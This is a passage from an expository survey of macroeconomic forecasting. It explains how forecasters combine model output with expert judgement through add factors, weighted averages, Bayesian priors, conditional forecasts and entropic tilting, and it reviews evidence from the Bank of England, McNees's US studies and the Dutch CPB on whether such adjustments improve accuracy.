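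Repeating a single quarter's growth is risky in a five-year forecast, because one odd quarter affects every later figure. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, recommend a smoother method that Martinez, Castle and Hendry published in 2022. It averages growth over the previous two years. For quarterly data, the simplest version is

x(T+h) = x(T) + h × [x(T) − x(T−8)] / 8

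where h is the number of quarters ahead. Suppose that quarterly growth varies independently around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Five years ahead, the typical error in the level of x is about 10 per cent if the forecaster repeats the last quarter's growth and about 4 per cent with the two-year average. In exchange, the average takes two years to absorb a break fully. Castle, Hendry and Martinez urge the OBR to compare its productivity forecasts with this method, because for years those forecasts assumed a return to faster growth.

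### UK inflation, 2021 to 2023

The Bank of England's forecasts missed most of the rise in UK inflation that began in 2021, and the Bank has acknowledged that they have been consistently too low since mid-2021, by nearly two percentage points (Eastern Eye, *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*). Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the shocks were unpredictable but that slow reactions made the errors worse. They propose watching for large one-step-ahead forecast errors that keep growing in the same direction, and changing the model as soon as they appear.

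Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, work through the method month by month. Their model contains no economics. It describes the price level as a trend that has changed direction several times since 2010 and that, by March 2021, was rising by 0.85 per cent a year. In April 2021 prices came in 0.7 per cent above the forecast. One month cannot show whether that is a one-off, a permanent step up or the start of a faster trend, and the possibilities soon diverge. The table gives the price level relative to the old trend under each:

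| Interpretation of the 0.7 per cent error | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent step | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New straight trend | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| New trend that flattens out | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The flattening trend is logarithmic. Its height k months after the break is c × ln(k + 1), so a single error of 0.7 one month after the break sets c at 0.7 / ln 2, or about 1.

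Castle and colleagues treated the April error as a one-off and kept the old trend. When May's forecast also failed, they tested which new trend could replace the two separate corrections. The flattening trend passed, and the model then forecast the price level up to September 2021 with an RMSE of 0.15 per cent. The model failed again in October 2021, so they added a straight trend. It failed once more in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they added another flattening trend. With that change and data up to April 2022, the model tracked prices up to September 2023 with an RMSE of 0.47 per cent, and its forecasts of annual inflation captured the first eight monthly falls after the peak.

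Castle and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy comes partly from the way annual inflation is calculated. It compares prices with those of a year earlier, so it falls once a jump in prices is more than twelve months old, even if prices are still rising. The accuracy is also less surprising because they made the forecasts after they knew how events had turned out. They selected the new trends with statistical tests but dated the start of the second break to August 2021 by inspecting a chart of the errors, so the method still needed some judgement.

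Simulations give a fairer idea of how often such a method would work. Castle and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial series with a change of trend and 10,000 without one. When the change was at least four times the usual noise, the first error revealed it more than 90 per cent of the time. When the change was twice the noise, detection took two errors. False alarms occurred about 1 per cent of the time.

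The method could not have predicted the shocks, and it missed each break when it came, including three within about a year. The Bank's errors were not unusual. Coroneo (2025) concludes in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. One such benchmark, which assumes that inflation will stay where it is, had a one-quarter-ahead RMSE of 2.3 points from 2019 to 2023. The Economics Observatory notes that other central banks made similar errors in 2022, though it thinks an agile Bank could have done more.

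A central bank also needs to know why prices are rising. In an earlier version of the work, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) ask what the Monetary Policy Committee would have made of an accurate forecast in April 2022, before most of its interest rate rises. It might have concluded that interest rates affect inflation slowly and weakly, or that energy prices were driving inflation and would do so whatever the Bank did. Or the rate rises might have lowered inflation to the path that the model happened to forecast. A trend cannot show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different policy. The method is more useful as a warning that forecasters should re-examine their main model, and its inventors propose that the Bank use it alongside its existing models.

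### The Sims–Lucas objection

Add factors had a poor reputation among academic economists for decades. Castle and colleagues recall that in the 1960s some called them "con adjustments". Hendry once asked a Federal Reserve economist why he adjusted his forecasts if his model was good. Hendry changed his mind about such adjustments after advising a parliamentary committee on forecasting in 1991.

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when government policy changes, so equations estimated under one policy will not hold under another. Christopher Sims argued in 1980 that modellers often had no good grounds for leaving particular variables out of particular equations. According to McNees, critics of large models took the adjustments themselves as evidence that the models are "incredible" and "provide no useful information".

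The two-equation model of wages and inflation shows why this is a serious charge. The forecaster can produce any wage forecast with one add factor, and any combination of wage and inflation forecasts by putting a second in the inflation equation. If the published forecast turns out to be accurate, that may be due entirely to the forecaster's judgement. Accurate published forecasts are therefore not a good reason to trust the model's answer to a policy question, such as what a tax rise would do.

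Many modellers accepted that their models needed "tender loving care" but denied that this made them worthless. McNees argues that a systematic procedure helps a forecaster to combine scattered information, and that even a flawed model does this better than unaided intuition. In the example, a forecaster who sets wage growth at 3.5 per cent must accept inflation of 2.25 per cent unless they also change the inflation equation. The model contributes the link between the two figures. It contributes less with each further equation the forecaster overrides, and nothing if they override them all.

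A fixed rule avoids much of the objection. McNees counted automatic corrections for recent errors as part of the model, because the forecaster did not vary them from one round to the next. Anyone can test such a rule on past data, but not an adjustment that exists only in a committee's discussion. In their survey *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Fildes and Stekler (1999) concluded that the evidence on accuracy also favoured judgemental adjustment, though accuracy does not answer the point about policy questions.

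Work on structural breaks weakens the claim that a good model would need no adjustment. Hendry's two models of money holdings were identical on data from before 1984, because the interest rate that distinguished them was zero until then, so no test on those data could have shown which would fail. Lucas could fairly reply that a change in the law is the kind of event he had warned about.

An add factor that keeps the same sign for several rounds is harder to defend, and is a reason to re-estimate the equation. In his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned that ad hoc judgements, and the habit of making small changes to the previous forecast, may hide deeper faults in the models. He asked staff to report large errors and their sources, and to re-examine any variable whose forecast consistently depends more on judgement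 than on the model. Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* reproduces his recommendations.

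## Formal ways to combine judgement with a model

An add factor shows how far a forecaster adjusted an equation's result, but not how sure the forecaster was or how much to trust the model. Several statistical methods require the forecaster to state both, then produce the forecast with a formula that anyone can repeat. Depending on the method, the judgement may be a complete rival forecast, a belief about a long-run average, a path for one variable or a view of the range of outcomes.

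### Weighted averages

The simplest method needs two finished forecasts of the same figure, say one from a model and one from an expert, and a record of past errors for each. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the model's errors, σ₂ that of the expert's, and ρ the correlation between them. If neither forecast is biased, an average that gives the model a weight of w has an error variance of

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

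The weight that makes this as small as possible, which Bates and Granger published in 1969, is

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the expert's 1.0, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the model is (1 − 0.6) / (1.44 + 1 − 1.2), or 0.32. If the model predicts growth of 2.5 per cent and the expert 1.5, the combined forecast is 1.8. The model is less accurate than the expert but still gets about a third of the weight, because some of its errors offset the expert's.

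Experts who start from the model forecast tend to share its errors, which raises the correlation. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that one weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.83. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weight on the model is −0.29 and the combined forecast is 1.2 per cent, further from the model than the expert went. In effect, this corrects for an expert who habitually adjusts too little. But the average squared error falls only from 1.00 for the expert alone to 0.98.

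In practice nobody knows the standard deviations or the correlation, so forecasters have to estimate the weight from past errors. A wrong weight adds (w − w*)² × 1.24 to the average squared error in the first example, where 1.24 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights are wrong by 0.18, which costs only 0.04. A weight estimated from eight past forecasts is typically wrong by 0.34, which costs 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one forecast to the next, the results are:

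| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.44 |
| Expert alone | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.91 |
| Best weight, if someone knew it | 0.87 |
| Weight estimated from 8 past forecasts | 1.02 |
| Weight estimated from 30 past forecasts | 0.90 |

Ignoring the model would be better than estimating its weight from only eight forecasts. An estimated weight beats equal weights only after about 25 forecasts, which would take 25 years for a fiscal council that forecasts once a year. Claeskens and colleagues add that estimating the weight can introduce bias even when both original forecasts are unbiased, because the same data usually influence the weight and the forecasts.

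This agrees with experience. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and reports that simple averages are hard to beat. Genre and colleagues (2013) tested many weighting schemes on forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment, and few did better than the simple average. Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed this to the uncertainty of estimated weights. They advised forecasters who still want to estimate weights to ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, this gives the model a weight of 0.41, which is not the best weight but raises the error by only 0.01. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives another reason to be modest about any choice of weights, because the usual accuracy tests can seldom distinguish one set from another.

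Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights can be less accurate than using the expert's alone. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.2, averaging would raise the squared error from the expert's 1.00 to 1.75. If forecasters use different weights for consumption, investment and trade, the combined components no longer add up to the combined GDP forecast.

### Priors

Bayesian statistics treats a belief as if it were extra data. The expert supplies a prior, which is a probability distribution for some unknown quantity before anyone looks at the data. Take a country with eight years of figures in which growth averaged 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An expert who has studied similar countries thinks that long-run growth is about 2 per cent, and expresses the uncertainty as a standard deviation of 0.5. If both distributions are normal and the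 years are independent, the combined estimate is

estimate = (n × average in the data + k × prior mean) / (n + k)

The number of years of data, n, is 8, and k is the variance of annual growth divided by the variance of the prior, 2.25/0.25 = 9. The prior therefore counts as much as nine more years of data in which growth averaged 2 per cent. Growth averaged 3 per cent in the eight years of actual data, so the estimate is (8 × 3 + 9 × 2)/17, or about 2.5 per cent. Using 2.5 per cent instead of 3 lowers output at the end of a five-year budget forecast by about 2.5 per cent.

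The result depends on how sure the expert is:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Years of data it is worth | Estimate with 8 years of data | Estimate with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 56 | 2.1% | 2.3% |

An expert who claims to know long-run growth to within 0.2 points is claiming more precision than half a century of statistics would provide, and the formula uses that claim whether or not it is justified. Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice if the expert formed the belief by looking at the eight years of data. The formula requires a belief based on other evidence.

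Priors matter even more in a VAR, where short samples leave too little data for each coefficient. The best known, the Minnesota prior, comes from Robert Litterman's work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in the 1980s. It starts from the belief that each variable is best predicted by its own last value or, for growth rates, by a constant. Every other coefficient has a prior mean of zero, and the prior is tighter for values further in the past. In the common version, the prior's standard deviation is λ for the latest quarter, λ/2 for the one before, and so on, adjusted for differences in how much the variables fluctuate.

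Suppose λ is 0.2 and the data alone give a coefficient of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.4. Considered on its own, the coefficient shrinks to 0.12 if it is on the latest quarter and to 0.01 if it is on the quarter a year ago. The VAR therefore keeps an effect only where the evidence for it is strong.

Larger models need tighter priors. *Combining Bayesian VAR and survey density forecasts*, by Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues, sets λ at 0.2 for a VAR with three variables and at 0.1 for one with 19. *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer, 2026) estimates a US model with 37 variables and 19 past quarters of each. Each equation has 704 coefficients but there are only 225 quarters of data, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The paper's prior shrinks most coefficients almost to zero and leaves a few large ones nearly unchanged.

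These priors describe how economic series usually behave, and they do not contain anyone's view of a particular economy. To add one, forecasters can write the VAR in terms of distances from a long-run average, µ:

growth(t) − µ = 0.5 × [growth(t−1) − µ]

A prior on µ, the long-run average, then determines the growth rate the forecast settles at. If growth is now zero, µ is 2.5 and half the gap closes each period, the forecasts for the next three periods are 1.25, 1.9 and 2.2 per cent. Bańbura and colleagues centre the prior for µ on the long-run predictions that Consensus Economics collects from forecasters, an approach known as a democratic prior. Like the equilibrium-correction models that Hendry criticised, this approach gives misleading forecasts if the long-run average shifts. Some of Bańbura and colleagues' models let µ change over time and tie it to the latest long-run surveys, which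 helps only if the forecasters surveyed notice the shift.

### Conditional forecasts

When an expert has a view about only one variable, a conditional forecast can fix the path of that variable and use the model to find the most likely paths for the others. The OBR does something similar when it takes oil prices and interest rates from financial markets.

A model with two variables shows the steps. Let d be an unexpected change in demand and m an unexpected change in interest rate policy. They are independent, and each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

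interest rate = model forecast + 0.8d + 0.6m

growth = model forecast + d − 0.5m

The expert expects an interest rate one point below the model forecast, so 0.8d + 0.6m must equal −1. Many pairs of shocks satisfy this. Because both shocks are normal, the most likely pair is the one with the smallest sum of squares, d = −0.8 and m = −0.6. Growth is then 0.5 points below the model forecast. The method gives a full distribution for growth, and fixing the interest rate reduces its standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.

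Forecasters had calculated conditional forecasts since the 1980s, but they published single paths without ranges. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1998) showed how to simulate the full distribution, including uncertainty about the coefficients. A computer first draws future shocks that satisfy the condition, using one set of coefficients. It then adds the resulting path to the historical data and draws new coefficients from the longer series. It repeats these two steps thousands of times and discards the early rounds. Drawing the coefficients from past data alone would be wrong, because the condition also carries information about them. Waggoner and Zha found that ignoring uncertainty about the coefficients, which is largest in short samples, can give misleading results.

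A conditional forecast can use hard conditions, which fix a variable exactly, or soft conditions, which only keep it within a range, such as an interest rate between 3 and 4 per cent. For a soft condition, the computer can draw paths without the restriction and keep only those that stay inside the range. Recent work, including *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024), extends these methods to large models and to several conditions at once.

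### Structural scenarios

In the example, a lower interest rate went with weaker growth because the calculation used the most likely reason for a low rate, which in this model is weak demand. This result would seem odd to someone who expected a rate cut to stimulate the economy.

A structural scenario also specifies what causes the interest rate path. If only interest rate policy may depart from its usual behaviour, d stays at zero on average and m must be −1/0.6, or −1.67. Growth is then 0.83 points above the model forecast. Without this condition, the same interest rate path has the opposite effect on growth.

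*Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) shows with US data that a forecast based on an assumed interest rate depends on why the rate changes. In its scenario, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate falls to 1 per cent and stays there for two years. An ordinary conditional forecast gave lower growth and inflation than the model forecast, because the Federal Reserve mostly changes rates in response to the economy. When changes in policy alone drove the rate, growth and inflation were both higher.

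Placing conditions on shocks requires an extra layer of judgement, because the forecast then depends on how the modeller separates the shocks. Waggoner and Zha proved that it does not when the conditions apply only to variables. Data on interest rates and growth cannot by themselves separate a demand shock from a policy shock, so the modeller must make an assumption, for example that a policy tightening never raises inflation.

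Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer applied the method to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. They took three oil price paths from earlier work by Kilian and colleagues and fed them into their 37-variable model. When they did not restrict the cause of the price rise, the model combined an oil price shock of about two standard deviations with a boom in demand, because in past data oil prices have often risen when the world economy was strong. Growth at first rose above the no-scenario forecast, by 1 to 2.5 percentage points at its peak. When they required the oil price shock to account for the whole rise, growth fell up to about a point below that forecast, and the chance of a contraction was more than one in four in the two worse scenarios. Inflation rose in every version. A forecaster who fixed the oil price without asking why it had risen could have got the direction of the growth effect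 wrong.

The restricted version needed an oil price shock of about six standard deviations in the first quarter. Under the model's assumptions, a shock that large would happen about once in a billion quarters, so the forecast uses the model far outside the range of events it was estimated on. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues propose measuring how far the required shocks are from normal and treating the results as reliable only when the distance is moderate. When the distance is larger, Lucas's objection about changes in behaviour applies.

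Conditional forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. If the interest rate departs from the path the expert fixed, a wrong growth forecast may be due to the path or to the model. Clark and McCracken (2015) developed tests for such forecasts in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*. They noted that little work existed on evaluating them, although several central banks publish them routinely.

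### Entropic tilting

Fixing a path is too strong a statement for most experts. Someone who thinks growth will average 1 per cent does not mean that it will be exactly 1 per cent. Entropic tilting takes the weaker statement. Its inputs are the model's density forecast, p(x), and one or more facts that the expert wants the final distribution to satisfy. Its output is the distribution f(x) that satisfies them while staying as close as possible to the model's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

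distance = average of log[f(x)/p(x)], taken over f

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the expert states only a mean, the closest distribution always has the form

f(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(τx)

where τ is the number that makes the mean come out right. Suppose that the model forecast for growth is normal with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the expert's mean is 1. Then τ is −1, so the method multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−x) and rescales the total to one. Zero growth becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to growth of 2 per cent as it was before. Adding the exponents shows what happens to the shape:

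−(x − 2)²/2 − x = −(x − 1)²/2 − 3/2

The last term is a constant that disappears in the rescaling, leaving a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The variance is unchanged because the expert expressed no view about uncertainty. If the expert also wanted a standard deviation of 0.5, the multiplier would be exp(2x − 1.5x²), giving a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25.

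Forecasters normally work with thousands of simulated outcomes, and the method gives each a new weight. In a model with several variables, each simulated outcome includes a value for every variable, so reweighting to adjust the forecast for one also changes the forecasts for the others. If growth and inflation each have a standard deviation of one point and their correlation is 0.5, lowering mean growth by one point lowers mean inflation by half a point.

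Experts can also state probabilities, and Tallman and West (2022) derive an exact solution for this case in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*. The model above gives a 2.3 per cent chance that growth will be negative. If the expert puts it at 10 per cent, the weight on every negative outcome is multiplied by 10/2.3, or about 4.4, and the weight on every other outcome by 90/97.7, or about 0.92. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) uses tilting similarly to fill in scenarios for which experts have supplied only a few figures.

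Reweighting a model's simulated outcomes to match an expert's mean fails when the expert and the model are far apart. Tallman and West recommend checking the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With a normal model forecast and 10,000 simulated outcomes, moving the mean by one standard deviation leaves an effective sample of about 3,700. Moving it by two leaves a few hundred, and moving it by three leaves only about ten. If the expert's mean lies beyond every simulated outcome, no set of weights can match it.

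A more serious limitation of tilting is that it accepts the expert's figure in full. A weighted average or a prior lets forecasters give an unreliable expert less influence, but tilting moves the mean to 1 per cent whether the expert has a good record or none. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) makes the related point that imposing an outside figure is a decision, because the figure did not come from the model's own probabilities. The formula does not show whether that decision is wise, so forecasters have to test it on past data.

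### Tilting to the European Central Bank's survey

Bańbura and colleagues carried out such a test. Every quarter since 1999, the European Central Bank (ECB) has asked professional forecasters to predict euro-area growth and inflation and to give the probability that each will fall within certain ranges. They compared the forecasters' answers from 2001 to 2019 with forecasts from 13 models, mostly Bayesian VARs, using the data available at the time of each survey.

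The survey's central forecasts were good, and mostly better than the models', but its ranges were too narrow, so outcomes fell outside them far too often. The study then pooled the models by taking a weighted average of their density forecasts, with weights chosen for past accuracy. Here the estimated weights did beat equal ones. Finally, the study tilted each model's forecast to match the survey's mean, or its mean and variance, before pooling.

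The table gives each method's error relative to the untilted pool, using a score that compares the whole forecast distribution with the outturn. A figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than that pool.

| Method | Growth, one year ahead | Growth, two years ahead | Inflation, one year ahead | Inflation, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
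| Survey added to the pool as another model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Models tilted to the survey's mean | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Models tilted to its mean and variance | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Tilting the model's forecasts to match the survey's mean improved three of the four by 6 to 8 per cent and made the two-year growth forecast worse. Matching the survey's variance as well gave a worse score than matching the mean alone for every forecast. On a second score, which heavily penalises a forecast for giving almost no probability to what then happened, matching both was worse than not tilting at all in all four cases. A test of tilting on UK growth and inflation forecasts gave similar results at short horizons.

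Some of the damage came from the questionnaire. In early 2009 the lowest range that forecasters could choose covered all growth below −1.1 per cent. Growth was close to −5 per cent, and forecasters had no way to specify a slump that deep. The ECB later added lower ranges. The questionnaire does not explain the whole result, because the first score is less sensitive to extremes and gives the same ranking.

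Tilting can also help correct a model's forecasts after a structural break. In *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, Ganics and Odendahl found that their VAR overpredicted growth after the financial crisis, and that tilting it to the same survey reduced the overprediction. Tilting also improved forecasts of variables that the survey did not cover.

The finding about variances reversed during the pandemic. Once the models included data for 2020, their forecasts of annual growth in mid-2021 ranged from −40 to +40 per cent. The survey's ranges, too narrow in normal years, now made the forecasts usable, and tilting to both the survey's mean and its variance improved them. In the forecast for late 2020, however, the survey was so far from the models that some of the tilted distributions had two peaks. The evidence for the reversal covers only a few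 quarters, and Bańbura and colleagues had not adapted their models to the extreme data. Adapted models might have gained less from the survey.

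## Whether adjustments make forecasts more accurate

A fair test of adjustment compares two forecasts from the same model on the same date, one from before the forecaster's changes and one from after. Forecasters seldom publish the first, so many studies compare adjusted forecasts from one model with unadjusted forecasts from another. McNees made several such comparisons for the United States, and the results varied with the unadjusted model. From 1976 to 1989, the average RMSE of four well-known forecasters who adjusted their models was 14 per cent lower than that of some simple unadjusted equations. In the 1980s the same four were far better than a Bayesian VAR at forecasting inflation, but worse at forecasting unemployment a year or more ahead. From 1983 to 1989, the economist Ray Fair's large unadjusted model forecast output more accurately than the four did, but interest rates and unemployment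 less accurately. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of judgement, because the forecasters who adjusted also used different models.

The choice of outturn also affects the size of the errors. Fildes and Stekler report that forecasts of US output growth for 1971 to 1976 missed by 1.86 percentage points on average when McNees compared them with the data available in 1976, and by 1.55 points when he used the data available in 1985.

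### Finding the unadjusted forecast

Some researchers have obtained the missing unadjusted forecast directly. McNees persuaded four forecasters to share theirs, and researchers at the CPB, the Dutch forecasting bureau, reran old versions of its model. Where neither is possible, researchers need a substitute.

The simplest is the no-change forecast, which assumes that next year's growth will equal this year's. Franses and de Bruijn (2015), in *Benchmarking judgmentally adjusted forecasts*, also try to recover the model forecast from the published one. They assume that the published forecast, f, is the sum of a model forecast, m, and an expert's contribution that is unrelated to it. They then fit a line, outturn = α + βm, treating the expert's contribution as if it were measurement error in m. This gives an estimate of the model forecast for each year:

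m = f + [β / (β² + δ)] × (outturn − α − βf)

δ measures the size of the random variation in outturns relative to that of the expert's contributions, and is set to 1. For the IMF's forecasts of US growth from 1991 to 2013, α is −5.7 and β is 3.4. The IMF forecast growth of about 0.05 per cent for 2009, and the outturn was −2.8 per cent. The formula gives a model forecast of 0.8 per cent, which implies that IMF staff cut the model's forecast by about three-quarters of a point.

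The published IMF forecast was closer to the outturn than both the no-change forecast and the estimated model forecast in 27 per cent of years. For a Dutch growth indicator, this happened in 21 per cent of quarters. Franses and de Bruijn conclude that adjustment helps most in the early stages of a recovery, but the evidence for this is thin. The IMF forecast was closest in 1992, 2002 to 2005 and 2013. The quarters when the Dutch forecast was closest include the first three of 2008, when growth was slowing, and the third of 2012, after which growth fell further.

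The method also gives the estimated model forecast an unfair advantage, because the formula uses the outturn, which no forecaster could have known. And it requires the expert's contribution to be unrelated to the model forecast, but the size of the CPB experts' adjustments depended on what the model predicted.

Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, studies thousands of predictions of US growth that economists gave to Bloomberg from 2000 to 2022, shortly before the official figures came out. Pedersen uses the median prediction as a substitute for a model forecast and treats each economist's distance from it as judgement. More than 70 per cent of the economists would have been more accurate if they had reported the median.

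Their judgement may still have been useful, because the median contains judgement as well. Suppose that each economist's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging many forecasts removes nearly all of the individual parts, so the average has a squared error of about 1, compared with about 2 for each economist. Almost everyone does worse than the average, even though their judgements produced it. Pedersen's more useful finding is that judgement persists. About a tenth of an economist's distance from the median carried over to the same prediction a quarter later, which may mean that some economists start from their previous view and adjust it.

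### Four American forecasters

McNees's test of the four who gave him their unadjusted forecasts covered 21 variables over about three years in the late 1980s. Adjustment brought 62 per cent of the 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts closer to the outturn. The share was 57 per cent for forecasts a year ahead and 58 per cent for two years ahead, and it varied widely between variables:

| Share of forecasts that adjustment improved | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
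|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Consumer prices | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Output price index (GNP deflator) | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| Real output | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Exports | 63% | 47% | 30% |
| Change in companies' stocks of goods | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| All 21 variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |

Counting improvements could hide a few very bad adjustments, so McNees also compared RMSEs. At one quarter ahead, adjustment lowered the RMSE in 54 of the 71 forecaster-variable pairs. The gain was smaller at longer horizons. Adjustment lowered the average RMSE across forecasters for 18 of the 21 variables at one quarter, 14 at four quarters and 11 at eight.

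Timely data explain the good results for interest rates. Forecasters did worst with imports and companies' stocks of goods, for which they had little reliable information at the time. McNees thinks they would have done better to leave the model's forecasts unadjusted until the figures came out. But adjustment also improved 74 per cent of one-quarter-ahead forecasts of corporate profits, which statisticians publish late, so timely data do not explain all the good results.

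The four forecasters also differed. One improved 68 per cent of its one-quarter-ahead forecasts but only 33 per cent of those for two years ahead. Another improved 55 per cent at one quarter and 64 per cent at two years. McNees suggests that some may care more about the next quarter, because clients judge them by the latest figures, while others focus on the longer term, which matters for planning.

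These results are less certain than the sample size implies. If all 841 forecasts were independent, chance would typically move the share improved by 1.7 percentage points, and a share of 62 per cent would be very unlikely to arise by luck. But the forecasts cover only about a dozen quarters, and a forecaster who decides that the economy is strengthening will adjust many variables at once. If the 841 forecasts contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, the typical chance movement would be 7 points, and 62 per cent would be less than two standard errors from an even split. According to Pedersen, a 1995 study by Michael Clements that used unpublished UK model forecasts also found that adjustment tended to improve accuracy, which is some reassurance.

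### Adjustments that are too large

McNees also asked whether the forecasters adjusted by the right amount. He divided each adjustment by the error of the model forecast:

J = (published forecast − model forecast) / (outturn − model forecast)

If J is 1, the adjustment exactly cancels the model's error. Suppose that the model predicts growth of 2 per cent and the outturn is 3 per cent. The table shows what different published forecasts would mean, and how often each case occurred among the 841 forecasts:

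| Published forecast | J | Forecast error | Effect of the adjustment | Share of McNees's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.2 | +1.2 | Wrong direction, so it does harm | 26% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Helps, but is too small | 46% |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Helps, but is too large | 17% |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Overshoots so far that it does harm | 11% |

In 54 per cent of cases, J was below 0 or above 1, so a smaller adjustment would have been more accurate. McNees concludes that forecasters tend to adjust too much. He links this to psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people give too much weight to the particular case in front of them and too little to the general pattern. The forecasters he studied were trained professionals with strong reasons to be accurate, unlike the volunteers in many psychology experiments.

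Even an ideal forecaster would seem to adjust too much half the time, so the figure of 54 per cent is less striking than it sounds. If a forecaster's adjustments are the best possible estimates of the model's errors, the outturn is as likely to be above the published forecast as below it. When this forecaster has adjusted upwards, J is between 0 and 1 if the outturn is above the published forecast, and negative or above 1 if it is below. McNees found that the difference between his figure and 50 per cent was statistically significant, but his test also treats the 841 forecasts as independent.

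McNees's second test is more convincing. For each forecaster and variable, he calculated the fraction of the adjustment, W, that would have given the lowest average squared error. A W of 1 means the adjustments were the right size on average, and a W of 0.7 means the forecaster should have made each one 30 per cent smaller. For forecasts one quarter ahead, W was noticeably below 1 in 32 of the 71 pairings of forecaster and variable, and noticeably above 1 in 13. He used a lenient standard for "noticeably", but reports that a strict one made the imbalance greater.

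Adjustments can be too large and still improve a forecast. Let A be the average squared adjustment. The full adjustment reduces the average squared error by

(2W − 1) × A

and the best fraction of it reduces the error by W² × A. If W is 0.7, the full adjustment gains 0.4A and the scaled-down one gains 0.49A, so over-adjusting costs less than a fifth of the possible benefit. If W is 0.5, the full adjustment gains nothing, although half of it would still help. Below 0.5, the forecaster would do better to publish the model forecast than to adjust it fully.

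Scaling an adjustment by W is the same as averaging the two forecasts with a weight of W on the expert's and 1 − W on the model's, so the problem with estimating weights from short records applies here too. Someone with a dozen past forecasts can learn that their adjustments tend to be too large, but not whether to cut them by 10 per cent or by 50.

### The Dutch planning bureau

The best public evidence from an official forecaster comes from the CPB. *One model and various experts* (Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser, 2011) compares the CPB's published forecasts for 1997 to 2008, which include the experts' adjustments, with forecasts recreated from its model alone. The experts' forecasts were far more accurate, especially over short horizons. The model forecasts were biased for a range of variables, and the experts' forecasts were more often unbiased. The experts adjusted upwards more often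 than downwards, and their adjustments were not correlated from one round to the next, so they were not simply repeating earlier adjustments.

A constant correction would probably have achieved part of this gain without an expert, by removing the average bias. The rest must come from knowing when the model would be wrong, and the advantage at short horizons suggests that much of that knowledge came from recent data. An earlier CPB paper, Kranendonk and Franses (2007), examined ten variables and found that adjustment brought the forecasts closer to the outturns for almost all of them. But adjustment made little difference on a test of whether a forecast was the best possible given the information available.

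*Evaluating CPB's Forecasts* (Franses, 2014) tests whether the CPB's large model and experts together forecast better than autoregressions, which predict a variable only from its own past values. The comparison covers annual forecasts of ten variables from 1971 to 2007. The CPB was significantly more accurate for seven of the ten, but averaging its forecasts with those of the autoregressions was significantly more accurate than using the CPB's alone for four of the ten.

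An average can only beat the CPB's own forecasts if the simple equations contain useful information that the CPB ignored or underweighted. Franses suggests that the experts might do better to adjust forecasts from simple models instead of forecasts from their own large model. That would be cheaper, and nobody has shown that it would be less accurate. But a finance ministry also needs consistent forecasts of wages, profits and spending to calculate tax receipts, and ten separate autoregressions would not provide them.

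### Federal Reserve staff

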